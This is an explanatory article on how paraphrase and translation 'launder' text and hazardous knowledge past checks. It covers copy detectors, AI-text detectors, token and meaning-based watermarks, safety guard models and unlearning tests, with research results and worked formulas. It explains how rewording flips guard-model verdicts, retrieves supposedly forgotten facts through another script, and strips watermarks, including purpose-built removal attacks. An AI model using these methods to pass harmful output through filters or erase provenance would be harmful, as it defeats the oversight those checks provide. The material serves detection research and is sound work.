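# Paraphrase and translation as ways to launder text and dangerous capabilities

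## What does it mean to launder text or knowledge by rewording it?

To launder a text is to change its wording so that a check no longer connects it to its origin or to the harm it could do. People usually do this by paraphrasing or translating. Both practices are ancient and mostly innocent, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do either in seconds. Many of the tools that schools, publishers and AI companies use to police text still depend heavily on wording. Plagiarism software looks for shared phrases, and safety filters can score two sentences with the same message very differently. Tests of the knowledge inside a model have the same weakness. Developers sometimes train a model to forget a dangerous or private fact, test it with one question, and conclude that the fact is gone, when a differently worded question would have retrieved it.

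### Surface form and meaning

The surface form of a text is its exact words, their order, and the script and language they are in. Its meaning is harder to define, and so is what counts as preserving it. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that researchers have no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase, and collects definitions ranging from "same meaning, different wording" to sentences that merely appear in similar contexts. Bhagat and Hovy explain in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013) that the logical definition requires strict equivalence, while linguists accept an approximate kind they call quasi-paraphrase, though "approximate" is itself hard to define.

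For laundering, a definition based on use works better than either. A transformation preserves meaning if it changes the surface form of a text but the reader can still do with it what the original allowed. For example, a translated recipe preserves meaning if a cook can still use it to bake the cake. A translated sonnet may fail this test even if it keeps every statement, because the reader wanted the sound of the original.

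A fourteen-word notice on a library door contains twelve overlapping three-word sequences, such as "the library will" and "library will close", ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Version | Text | Sequences shared with the original | Resemblance | Does the reader know when the library closes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The library will close at noon on Friday because the heating system needs repairs. | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | Yes |
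| Light paraphrase | The library will shut at noon on Friday because the heating system needs fixing. | 8 of 12 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Full rewrite | On Friday the library shuts at midday so that engineers can mend the heating. | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Translation | Die Bibliothek schließt am Freitag um zwölf Uhr mittags, weil die Heizungsanlage repariert werden muss. | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | Yes, in German |
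| Round-trip translation (into German and back) | The library closes on Friday at noon because the heating system has to be repaired. | 2 of 12 | 0.09 | Yes |
| One word reversed | The library will open at noon on Friday because the heating system needs repairs. | 9 of 12 | 0.60 | No |

The resemblance column uses a formula that Lyon, Malcolm and Dickerson applied to copy detection in *Detecting short passages of similar text in large document collections* (2001). If S(A) and S(B) are the sets of three-word sequences in two texts, then

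R = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|,

the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in both texts together. For the round trip that is 2 / (12 + 13 − 2), or about 0.09.

Rewording sharply reduces the overlap with the original, yet the reader loses nothing. The version in the last row, the only one that would mislead a visitor, overlaps with the original more than any of the accurate rewordings do. A checker can't solve this by lowering the threshold for suspicion, because a thorough rewrite overlaps with its source about as little as independently written texts overlap with each other. Lyon and colleagues give two independent news reports of the same vaccination campaign, which share 3 sequences out of 33 in one and 43 in the other. In a second pair, where they suspected a common source, 15 matched out of 29 and 23. They argued that superficial variation could not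 hide copying from their method, which holds for the light paraphrase above but not for the full rewrite.

Checks that compare longer sequences miss even more reworded text. The preprint server arXiv has publicly flagged overlapping articles since 2011, and *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) describes its system as comparing runs of seven words. Shorter runs catch stock phrases such as "this paper is organized as follows", which appears in tens of thousands of arXiv papers. But on the library notice, a seven-word check would match 3 of 8 sequences in the light paraphrase and none in the round trip.

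A text can usually be reworded more than once. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), fifty rounds of reprocessing produced between 24 and 31 distinct versions of a sentence on average. Repeated rewording does erode meaning, but slowly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated news texts between English and another language and scored their factual accuracy at each step. With French, the score fell by an average of 0.004 per iteration with one model and 0.007 with another. With German, it fell by 0.005 and 0.011.

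### What the checks measure

Rewording matters to three families of check, and they fail differently because they measure different things.

A provenance check is a test of where a text came from. Copy detectors, as above, count shared word sequences. AI-text detectors look for statistical traces of machine writing, often how predictable each word is to a language model. A text watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of tokens, the whole words or pieces of words that it reads and writes. Someone with the secret key can test for this pattern. If a model splits "repairs" into "repair" and "s" and keeps every other word whole, the fourteen-word notice becomes fifteen tokens. Replacing the tokens removes much of the evidence these checks use.

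An output filter checks whether a response is safe to show. Typically, a separate classifier, called the guard model, scores each response, and the system blocks those on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) work with guard models that give safety scores from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. In one example, the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scored 0.41. They call such a change of verdict a label flip. This one would block a harmless answer, but the worrying case is a flip that lets a harmful answer through.

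An unlearning evaluation asks whether a model still holds knowledge that its developers tried to remove. One common signal is the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer, computed token by token. If the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has probability 0.36, or 0.6 per token once one corrects for length by taking the square root. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, turn such likelihoods into a measure of residual access:

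residual access = (p after unlearning − p never taught) / (p before unlearning − p never taught).

"Never taught" refers to a comparison model that was not trained on the facts. With likelihoods of 0.90 before unlearning, 0.30 after it and 0.10 in the comparison model, a quarter of the access remains.

However, a model's likelihood of giving the right answer is measured for one particular version of a question. Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions written in Latin letters to remove a fact about an invented author from a model. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in ordinary Hindi script.

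### Laundering content and laundering a capability

Rewording can launder two different things: text and knowledge. In content laundering, a particular text, such as a copied article or an essay written by a chatbot, loses its traceable origin. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) uses "laundering" in this sense and distinguishes two kinds. Authorship obfuscation is paraphrasing human-written text, and plagiarism evasion is paraphrasing machine-written text.

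Capability laundering preserves a hazardous ability, rather than a particular text, in a form that a check does not recognise. An answer that is filtered in one language may get through in another, or a new question may draw out a fact that the model had supposedly forgotten. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also pass some of these abilities to a different model.

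Laundered text and laundered knowledge require different checks. A check for laundered text has to link the text to a particular source, and it should not flag two people who arrived at the same idea independently. A check for dangerous know-how can ignore authorship, but it has to recognise the know-how in wordings that nobody has written yet. It also has to catch loose summaries, since one too inexact to count as a paraphrase may still contain everything a person needs to act on it.

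Crude paraphrasing tools swap words for synonyms without regard to the field, so "convolutional neural network", a standard type of image-recognition model, becomes "convolutional brain organization". This hides copying from ordinary plagiarism checks, but it garbles the meaning, and the odd phrases can themselves be used to detect the rewording. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a screening tool had flagged more than 18,000 scientific articles with at least five such phrases, and that journals had retracted only about 2,900 of them. Language models make this mistake far less often, so these phrases are becoming less useful for detection.

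### Editing is not evasion

Nearly all rewording is ordinary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing is the most common work-related use of the chatbot. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the writing requests in that data involve changing a text the user supplied. People fix grammar, soften emails and write in a second language. Some of them remove a watermark or confuse a detector without knowing that either exists. That still counts as laundering here, because the term refers to the effect on such checks and not to the person's intent, which the text seldom reveals.

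Detectors struggle to distinguish text that a model has polished from text it has generated. Several scientific conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model but not generate them. Saha and colleagues had models polish only the language of reviews from before the chatbot era, then tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, which labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of these permitted reviews as simply AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), an older research detector flagged 6.8% of untouched human texts, and 40.9% after a model had made "extremely minor" edits.

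Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when a detector checks a large number of texts. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues point out that if all those reviews were innocent, a detector with a 3% false positive rate would wrongly accuse 2,250 reviewers, and one with a 0.1% rate would wrongly accuse 75.

### Reading a detection score

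This is why careful studies fix the false positive rate before they report other results. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 machine-written ones. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 10 of the human essays, a false positive rate of 1%, and then counts how many machine-written essays score above the threshold. If 700 do, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is 70%.

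The other common figure, AUC ("area under the curve"), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in five of the six machine-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

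AUC can make a detector look much better than it would be in practice, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. On one task in *PADBen*, Zha and colleagues report an AUC of 0.787 for a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 8.6% of the cases. The second figure is more relevant to deciding whether to discipline a student.

### Measuring whether the meaning stayed the same

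All these results depend on the reworded text keeping its original meaning. If the meaning changed, a filter may have been right to classify the text differently. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the meaning stayed the same, and every method they have for doing so is prone to its own kind of error.

Human ratings are the usual reference point for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In a widely used English test set, three people score each pair of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and the dataset records the average. An average of 4 can come from three scores of 4, or from two scores of 5 and a 2 from someone who saw a serious difference. *Aligned Machine* (2026) lists the known complaints that coarse scales miss subtle differences and that substantial disagreement persists even after averaging.

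Entailment tests are stricter. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts mean the same if each entails the other. The library rewrite fails this test because the original doesn't mention engineers, though the difference wouldn't matter to a visitor. Models can automate the test, but *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) found that entailment models give inconsistent verdicts on logically equivalent sentences, so rewording a sentence can change the result of a test meant to check whether rewording kept the meaning.

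The method that needs the least computing is embedding similarity. A model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and software computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where 1 means they point the same way. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that these scores mainly reflect topic and don't capture negation. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction drifted from the original. It raised an alarm at any cosine below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, and the guard caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning.

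The cause is the pattern in the last row of the library table, which is that reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and faithful full rewrites shared about 6%. When he held the overlap equal, the two best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so embeddings do carry some of the meaning. His sets are small, with ten pairs per condition and a single annotator. An entailment model did not fix the guard, since its AUC was 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53, close to chance, on a set written separately.

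Many recent studies ask a language model to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos did this and checked the model's verdicts against human ratings. Counting an average human rating of 4 or more as "same meaning", the model was right about 64% of the pairs it approved and found 57% of those it should have approved. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised the first figure to 92% but cut the second to under 7%. Some of their published examples still change the meaning. In one, "Don't let anyone in" is paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the guard model's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Part of that rise may be justified, because the second sentence lets authorised people in.

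These errors bias results in predictable directions. A lenient measure of sameness admits rewrites that changed the meaning, which makes a check look more fragile than it is. The check looks sturdier than it is when the measure rewards shared words, because thorough rewrites are then thrown out. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, note that the standard overlap scores for translation penalise valid paraphrases. They prefer to translate the text back into English, so that a judge can compare English with English. However, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) warns that a correct back-translation does not prove the intermediate translation was correct, although its own tests found current models largely robust to this problem.

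Under the definition by use, a more direct test is to give people the new text and see whether they can still do the task. This takes five minutes for a library notice, but nobody should try it with hazardous instructions, so researchers have to rely on the proxies.

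## Do watermarks and AI-text detectors survive paraphrase and translation?

A thorough paraphrase removes most of the evidence that token watermarks and AI-text detectors rely on, and translation removes nearly all of it. Some newer watermarks survive better because they attach the signal to meaning. In one 2026 comparison, two token watermarks identified almost every untouched passage but only 4% to 11% of passages that another model had fully rewritten. The best meaning-based watermark still identified 66% to 76%. A tester can also recover part of a watermark removed by translation by translating the text back.

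### How a token watermark works

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one, over and over. The most studied watermark, KGW (its inventors' initials), tilts that draw. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe how it works:

1. The software combines the preceding token, or several of them, with a secret key to get a number called the seed.
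2. The seed determines a random-looking split of the vocabulary into favoured ("green") tokens and the rest. The same preceding tokens and key always give the same split.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. Where only one word fits, the model usually picks it whatever its colour.
4. Someone with the key can later go through a text, recompute the split at every position and count the green tokens. This takes no access to the model.

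Let G be the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens, and g the share of green tokens expected by chance. The test score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the watermark has raised the share of green tokens to 70%. Then G is 140, the expected count without a watermark is 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. The score is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in a hundred million passages. A common threshold is 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

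In the library notice from the previous section, changing one word can spoil the evidence at two positions. Suppose the model wrote "close" after "will" because "close" was green there. A paraphraser changes it to "shut", which has only an even chance of being green. The next word, "at", hasn't changed, but the detector now computes its split from "shut" instead of "close", so "at" also has only an even chance of being green.

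Suppose each token in the 200-token passage has a 0.6 chance of surviving a paraphrase, independently of the others. With a seed of one preceding token, a position keeps its evidence only if both the token and its predecessor survive, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected surplus of green tokens then shrinks from 40 to 14.4, and the expected score drops to about 2.0, below even the 2.33 threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Longer passages have higher expected scores because the surplus grows in proportion to the length T, while the standard deviation grows only with √T. At 800 tokens, the expected score is about 4.1.

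Longer seeds make the problem worse, since every token in the seed has to survive as well.

| Preceding tokens in the seed | Positions that keep their evidence | Expected z at 200 tokens | Expected z at 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed green list) | 60% | 3.4 | 6.8 | about 280 |
| 1 | 36% | 2.0 | 4.1 | about 770 |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2 | 2.4 | about 2,100 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.7 | 1.5 | about 6,000 |

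These numbers are illustrative. Real paraphrasers rewrite some phrases completely and leave others alone, and when the surviving words are adjacent, the text keeps more evidence of the watermark than this calculation predicts. But experiments show the same trend. In *PASA*, Ai and He (2026) varied the seed length in their own watermark and then had a model replace words at a rate of 50%. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 72% with a seed of three tokens to 15% with a seed of eight.

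A scheme called Unigram ignores the preceding tokens and uses one green list for everything. Diaa and colleagues cite a proof that each edit can then change the score only by a bounded amount, so removing the mark from a sufficiently varied text takes a number of edits that grows with its length. But because Unigram favours the same words everywhere, an outsider who collects enough output can work out which they are. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe Unigram as highly robust but vulnerable to this kind of reverse engineering. Lengthening the seed makes the favoured words harder to work out but the watermark less robust.

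### SynthID-Text

Google uses the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has announced a version for Claude, for legal reasons explained in the next section. SynthID-Text also computes a seed from the key and several preceding tokens (three in the configuration Schäfer and colleagues tested), but it replaces the green list with a tournament.

The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. The system draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again in the next round using that round's scores, and the final winner becomes the next token. A literal tournament with thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the resulting probabilities directly.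 To test a text, the detector recomputes its tokens' scores and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

A single round with two words shows why this need not distort the writing. Suppose the model gives "close" and "shut" a probability of 0.5 each, and the seed scores "close" 1 and "shut" 0. "Shut" wins only if both draws come up "shut", which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "close" rises to 0.75. Other seeds favour "shut" just as often, so each word's probability averaged over all seeds is still 0.5.

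Schäfer and colleagues' quality results fit this. A language model comparing marked with unmarked passages showed almost no net preference against SynthID-Text, but it preferred unmarked text to KGW's by a net 11% of comparisons. Paraphrase still weakens SynthID-Text, because its tournament scores depend on the preceding tokens, as KGW's green list does. In the same tests, SynthID-Text identified 99.9% of untouched 200-token passages at a 1% false positive rate, but 35.1% after GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, had paraphrased them. KGW with the same seed length fell from 99.9% to 20.4%.

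### Detectors that need no watermark

DetectGPT, a research detector from 2023, relies on the fact that machine-written text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, where almost any small change makes the text less likely according to the model. Human text shows this pattern much less, and paraphrasing moves a text off its peak.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, made the best-known early measurement. They trained an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser, DIPPER, to rewrite whole paragraphs, and ran it on 300-token passages by GPT-2, an older model. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the originals and 4.6% of the most heavily paraphrased versions. GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and OpenAI's classifier at the time fell from 21.6% to 14.8%. Text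 with the KGW watermark remained the most detectable, though its detection rate fell from 100% to 57.2%.

Two of the three detectors missed most machine text even before it was paraphrased. On unparaphrased text from GPT-3.5, then a current model, DetectGPT detected none of it at a 1% false positive rate, and Krishna and colleagues had to raise the rate to 20% to have anything to measure. Paraphrasing raised detection by one other method, RankGen, a model built to score how well a continuation fits its opening. It flagged 13.5% of the originals and 28.5% of the heaviest paraphrases, perhaps because the paraphraser left traces of its own.

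By an embedding score, 94% of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2's text were at least as close in meaning to their originals as two professional translations of the same novel typically are to each other. The score can separate paraphrases from other paragraphs in the same book, but that is easier than detecting a reversed instruction, which embeddings did badly in the previous section. Some of these paraphrases may therefore have changed the content.

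The GPTZero figure comes from a 2023 version of the product and one paraphraser, so a teacher can't use it to predict what the current version would catch. Saha and colleagues tested the current Pangram and GPTZero in 2026, but they measured false alarms on human reviews that a model had polished, not how much paraphrased machine text the products catch. A detector that raises fewer false alarms on polished human drafts probably misses more machine drafts that a second model has paraphrased, because a model made the last edit in both cases. Research detectors still look weak, since Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, had a low catch rate on PADBen.

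### Searching the provider's own records

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the company that runs the model stores every output. When someone submits a suspect text, the company converts it into a vector that represents its meaning and searches the store for a close match. Because the search compares meaning rather than style or token choice, a paraphrase should still match its source.

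Krishna and colleagues tested the search on a store of 15 million outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 97.3% of paraphrased passages when the prompts came from novels and 80.4% when they came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is presumably harder because a store that size holds many passages on related topics. The method doesn't get weaker as models write more like people, which is why the researchers argue that the impossibility theorems in the next section do not apply to it.

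A service that produced a billion outputs a day would add the equivalent of 67 stores of 15 million outputs daily. A vector of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about three kilobytes, so the vectors alone would take up some three terabytes a day. A large company could afford the storage, but keeping detection accurate would be harder. Every added output is another chance for a text the service didn't generate to resemble something in the store, so the company has to keep raising the similarity threshold to hold the false positive rate at 1%, and a higher threshold misses more paraphrases. A store of 15 million outputs is too small to show how much accuracy would fall at that scale.

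Privacy may be the larger obstacle. The store would have to keep what the model wrote for everyone, including letters to doctors, legal drafts and private confessions. Deleting a user's texts would also delete the evidence that the model wrote them. A public lookup service would let anyone guess at the contents of somebody's private document and check for a match. Keeping only the vectors would reduce this exposure but not remove it, since a vector that can identify a paraphrase must still carry much of the content. The search also covers only one company's outputs and can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

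### Watermarks placed in meaning

Token watermarks fail under paraphrase for two reasons. Changing the preceding words changes the seed, and changing the word itself replaces a favoured token with one that may not be favoured. A watermark can address the first problem by computing the seed from the meaning of the preceding words, so that "will shut" and "will close" lead to nearly the same split. It can address the second by putting synonyms on the same side of the split.

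Schäfer and colleagues do both in a scheme called DEW, for "dual-embedding watermarking". At each step, one model turns the last few tokens into a context vector, and each likely next token gets its own vector. Secret random matrices scramble both kinds of vector so that outsiders can't reproduce the result, but similar vectors stay close together. The software then measures how well each candidate's vector lines up with the context vector and raises or lowers the candidate's score to match. "Close" and "shut" have similar vectors, so they receive similar adjustments. The detector repeats the calculation for the tokens in a text and adds up the adjustments.

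The DEW watermark's detection rate fell from 0.993 on untouched passages to 0.430 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on human-written text. With the threshold set on unwatermarked text from the same model, the rate fell from 0.986 to 0.352. A stronger version of the watermark had a detection rate of 0.627 after paraphrase under the first threshold, but the judge model then preferred the unwatermarked text more often. Two older watermarks that use the meaning of the context, SIR and ATW, were detected more often after paraphrase, at rates of 0.733 and 0.713. ATW's detector took about six seconds per text, over a hundred times as long as DEW's.

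An ablation test suggests why DEW is weaker against paraphrase. When Schäfer and colleagues removed the token meanings and kept only the context meaning, detection after paraphrase rose from 35% to 57%, but detection after translation into German fell from 44% to 4%. Context seems to be enough when a paraphrase stays in English, but DEW's design favours translation, where every word changes and token meaning matters.

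PASA, the scheme by Ai and He, sorts the whole vocabulary into only four clusters by meaning, computes the seed from the clusters of the preceding tokens, and places the mark in the choice of cluster. A replacement word often falls in the same cluster as the original, so the change doesn't affect detection. After DIPPER had rewritten the text, PASA identified 54% to 59% at a 1% false positive rate, depending on how much the sentences were reordered, while KGW fell from 48% to 31% as the reordering increased. With more than 500 clusters, PASA's detection of altered text dropped quickly, because the clusters become so small that the scheme is nearly a token watermark again. PASA's detector also needs a smaller language model with the same tokenizer as the original model.

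Other designs mark whole sentences instead of tokens. The model drafts many candidates for the next sentence, an encoder turns each into a vector, and the software keeps one whose vector falls in a region selected by the key. A faithful paraphrase is meant to stay in the same region. In early versions, the previous sentence determined which regions counted, so moving or merging sentences broke the mark, just as changing a word breaks KGW.

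*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence by using the same region for every sentence in a response. The detector isn't given that region, so it infers it from the direction in which most of the sentences lean. After the harder of two full-paragraph paraphrases, SAMark identified 73% to 90% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10% to 25% for SynthID-Text. The model had to generate about 47 tokens for each one in the final text. Diaa and colleagues point out that this majority vote returns whichever side a text already favours, so unwatermarked text will also score high if its sentences happen to lean the same way.

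Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, use a single secret direction instead of regions. If x₁ to xₙ are the sentence vectors, each scaled to length 1, A is their sum and ω is a random vector derived from the key, the score is

Z = (ω · A) / |A|.

For text unrelated to the key, Z follows a standard normal distribution. For each sentence it writes, the software compares 64 candidates and keeps the one that raises Z most. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the sum, so the score stays exactly the same, and dividing by |A| stops a repeated sentence from counting twice. A variant, SemField-PL, can push Z strongly positive or strongly negative, whichever suits the first sentence.

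Gumma and colleagues also ran twelve earlier schemes through the same tests, which makes theirs the most useful comparison so far. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for text from two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OPT-1.3B, after the hardest rewrite tested. In that rewrite, a much larger model reworded the whole document and avoided the original vocabulary where it could.

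| Scheme | What carries the mark | Untouched text (Qwen / OPT) | After full rewrite (Qwen / OPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Tokens | 99.6% / 99.8% | 10.6% / 4.2% |
| SynthID-Text | Tokens | 99.8% / 100% | 11.2% / 7.8% |
| SwordStamp | Parts of sentences | 96.6% / 99.8% | 18.0% / 20.8% |
| k-SwordStamp | Parts of sentences | 94.8% / 96.0% | 56.0% / 49.6% |
| SAMark | Sentences | 86.2% / 90.2% | 60.2% / 67.2% |
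| SemField | Sum of sentences | 97.2% / 97.4% | 71.4% / 69.4% |
| SemField-PL | Sum of sentences | 99.6% / 99.8% | 76.0% / 69.2% |

Rewriting lowered the average SemField score on OPT text from 4.4 to 3.1, against a threshold of about 2.56. The typical rewritten text still scores slightly above the threshold, but about three in ten fall below it. Adding unrelated material reduces detection more than rewriting does. When four fifths of the sentences in a document came from elsewhere, detection dropped to 37–53% for SemField and 21–29% for SemField-PL.

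SAMark did noticeably worse here than in the tests by Huo and colleagues. This may be partly because the models were smaller, with candidate sentences that vary in different ways, and partly because the rewriter was different. But it also fits a common pattern in this literature, where each new scheme does best in the comparison its inventors run. SemField's lead also needs to be retested by an outside group.

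SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp, by Diaa and colleagues, mark units smaller than a sentence. These units are divided by shifts in meaning instead of full stops, so splitting a sentence in two does less damage. Both schemes look weak in the table but strong in the paper that introduced them, which judged them by a different standard. Diaa and colleagues built an attack that exploits knowledge of how meaning-based marks work, and they counted it as successful only if the text escaped detection at a 5% false positive rate and kept at least 90% of its content. By that standard, the attack defeated four earlier schemes on 33% to 48% of documents, including 33% for SAMark, against which DIPPER succeeded on only 19%. The best attack on k-SwordStamp succeeded on 10.8%.

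Most of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results for k-SwordStamp comes from moving the false positive rate from 5% to 1%. At 5%, Gumma and colleagues found that it still identified 84% to 86% of fully rewritten texts from Qwen and OPT, and some of the 14% to 16% that escaped had presumably lost content. A school or publisher that checks thousands of texts needs the result at the stricter 1% rate. Most of the rates in this section also come from paraphrasers that weren't designed to defeat the particular scheme, and the gap between DIPPER and the purpose-built attack is a reason to treat those rates with caution. An attacker who had obtained the secret key and the detector succeeded against k-SwordStamp on 39.7% of documents.

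### What translation does to a watermark

Translation removes a token watermark because it replaces the words that carry it. The German version of the library notice shares words with the English one only by accident, so any green tokens the detector counts are there by chance. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this problem as cross-lingual consistency, meaning how well a watermark keeps its strength when the text changes language. They proposed X-SIR, which extends SIR by grouping words with the same meaning across languages and giving every word in a group the same boost, so a watermark that favours "close" also favours "schließen".

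Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, benchmarked X-SIR, KGW, Unigram and one other token watermark in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. All four worked well on unaltered text, but after translation AUC fell as low as 0.55 for KGW and 0.57 for Unigram, little better than guessing. X-SIR was more robust, though it kept more of its signal in translation into English than out of English, apparently because its word groups contain more English words than words from the other languages. Al Ghanim and colleagues also note that many people would remove a watermark accidentally when they ask a chatbot for text in one language, then translate and edit it for use in another.

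Schäfer and colleagues measured the same effect at a fixed threshold, set on human-written English to give a nominal 1% false positive rate. The table gives the detection rates.

| Scheme | Untouched | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9% | 20.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 35.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| X-SIR | 94.9% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 33.8% |
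| DEW | 99.3% | 43.0% | 55.5% | 33.7% |
| DEW, stronger mark | 99.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 39.3% |

The two token watermarks do barely better than the 1% that chance would give. DEW does best on translation, as its design would suggest, but its German detection rate overstates how well it works. Schäfer and colleagues warn that a threshold set on English text may not give the same false positive rate in German. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of the host model's unmarked English text, the stronger DEW caught 90.4% of the German translations. Yet when they compared marked German translations with unmarked ones, the AUC was only 0.756. A marked text above the threshold always outscores an unmarked one below it, so if f is the share of unmarked German translations above the threshold, the AUC must be at least 0.904 × (1 − f). For the AUC to be only 0.756, the detector must wrongly flag at least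 16% of unmarked German translations.

The result also depends on the model. When Schäfer and colleagues ran DEW on Gemma-7B with Gemma's own token vectors, it detected only 4% of German translations at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Using the token vectors of the first model, Llama-3.2-3B, brought detection back up to 51%.

German and French are also among the easiest languages for translation, since both have plenty of training text and share an alphabet with English. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that word structure, script and the way software splits text into tokens can all change the evidence, and that testing only in English can hide this. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Scaling Robustness to 100+ Languages via Back-Translation*, found that watermarks described as multilingual fail after translation into languages with medium or small amounts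 of training text. They trace the failure to the word groups. X-SIR can group "close" with "schließen" only if each is a single token in the model's vocabulary. In languages with less training text, the model splits most words into fragments, which have no dictionary meaning to group them by.

Their remedy, called STEAM, changes the test and leaves the watermark as it is. The detector translates the suspect text back into each language the model might have written it in, runs the ordinary watermark test on each version, and takes the strongest result. The library notice shows why this can work, and why it works better with short seeds. After translation into German and back, 10 of the notice's 14 original words remained. A seed of one token depends on pairs of neighbouring words, and 6 of the 13 pairs survived, but a seed of three tokens depends on runs of four words, and only 1 of the 11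 runs survived.

The first version of the work, *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, reported results for 17 languages. Compared with earlier multilingual methods, STEAM raised AUC by 0.19 on average and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 40 percentage points. It works with any watermark, and a provider can add languages later without changing the model. The current version covers 133 candidate languages and searches among them for the best back-translation.

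Taking the best of many results also gives unmarked text more chances to be wrongly flagged. If each test had a 1% false positive rate and the tests were independent, taking the best of 17 would wrongly flag about 16% of unmarked texts, and the best of 133 about 74%. Back-translations of the same text resemble each other, so the true increase is smaller, but the provider still has to set the threshold based on the best score that unmarked texts achieve across all the languages searched. A higher threshold misses some marked texts, so each added language has to recover more marked texts than it loses.

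## How robust can a text watermark be in principle, and what does the law require?

According to a 2023 theorem, anyone who can recognise a good answer and keep making small, acceptable edits to it can eventually remove any text watermark, though this may take a very long time. When researchers tried the method on three watermarks, it removed the mark without spoiling the text only about one time in ten. EU law now requires AI companies to mark the text their systems write, but it requires the marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

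### A random walk over good answers

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. A strong one has to survive anything an attacker with limited computing power can do without significantly lowering the quality of the text. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the attacker doesn't have the key or know the watermarking scheme.

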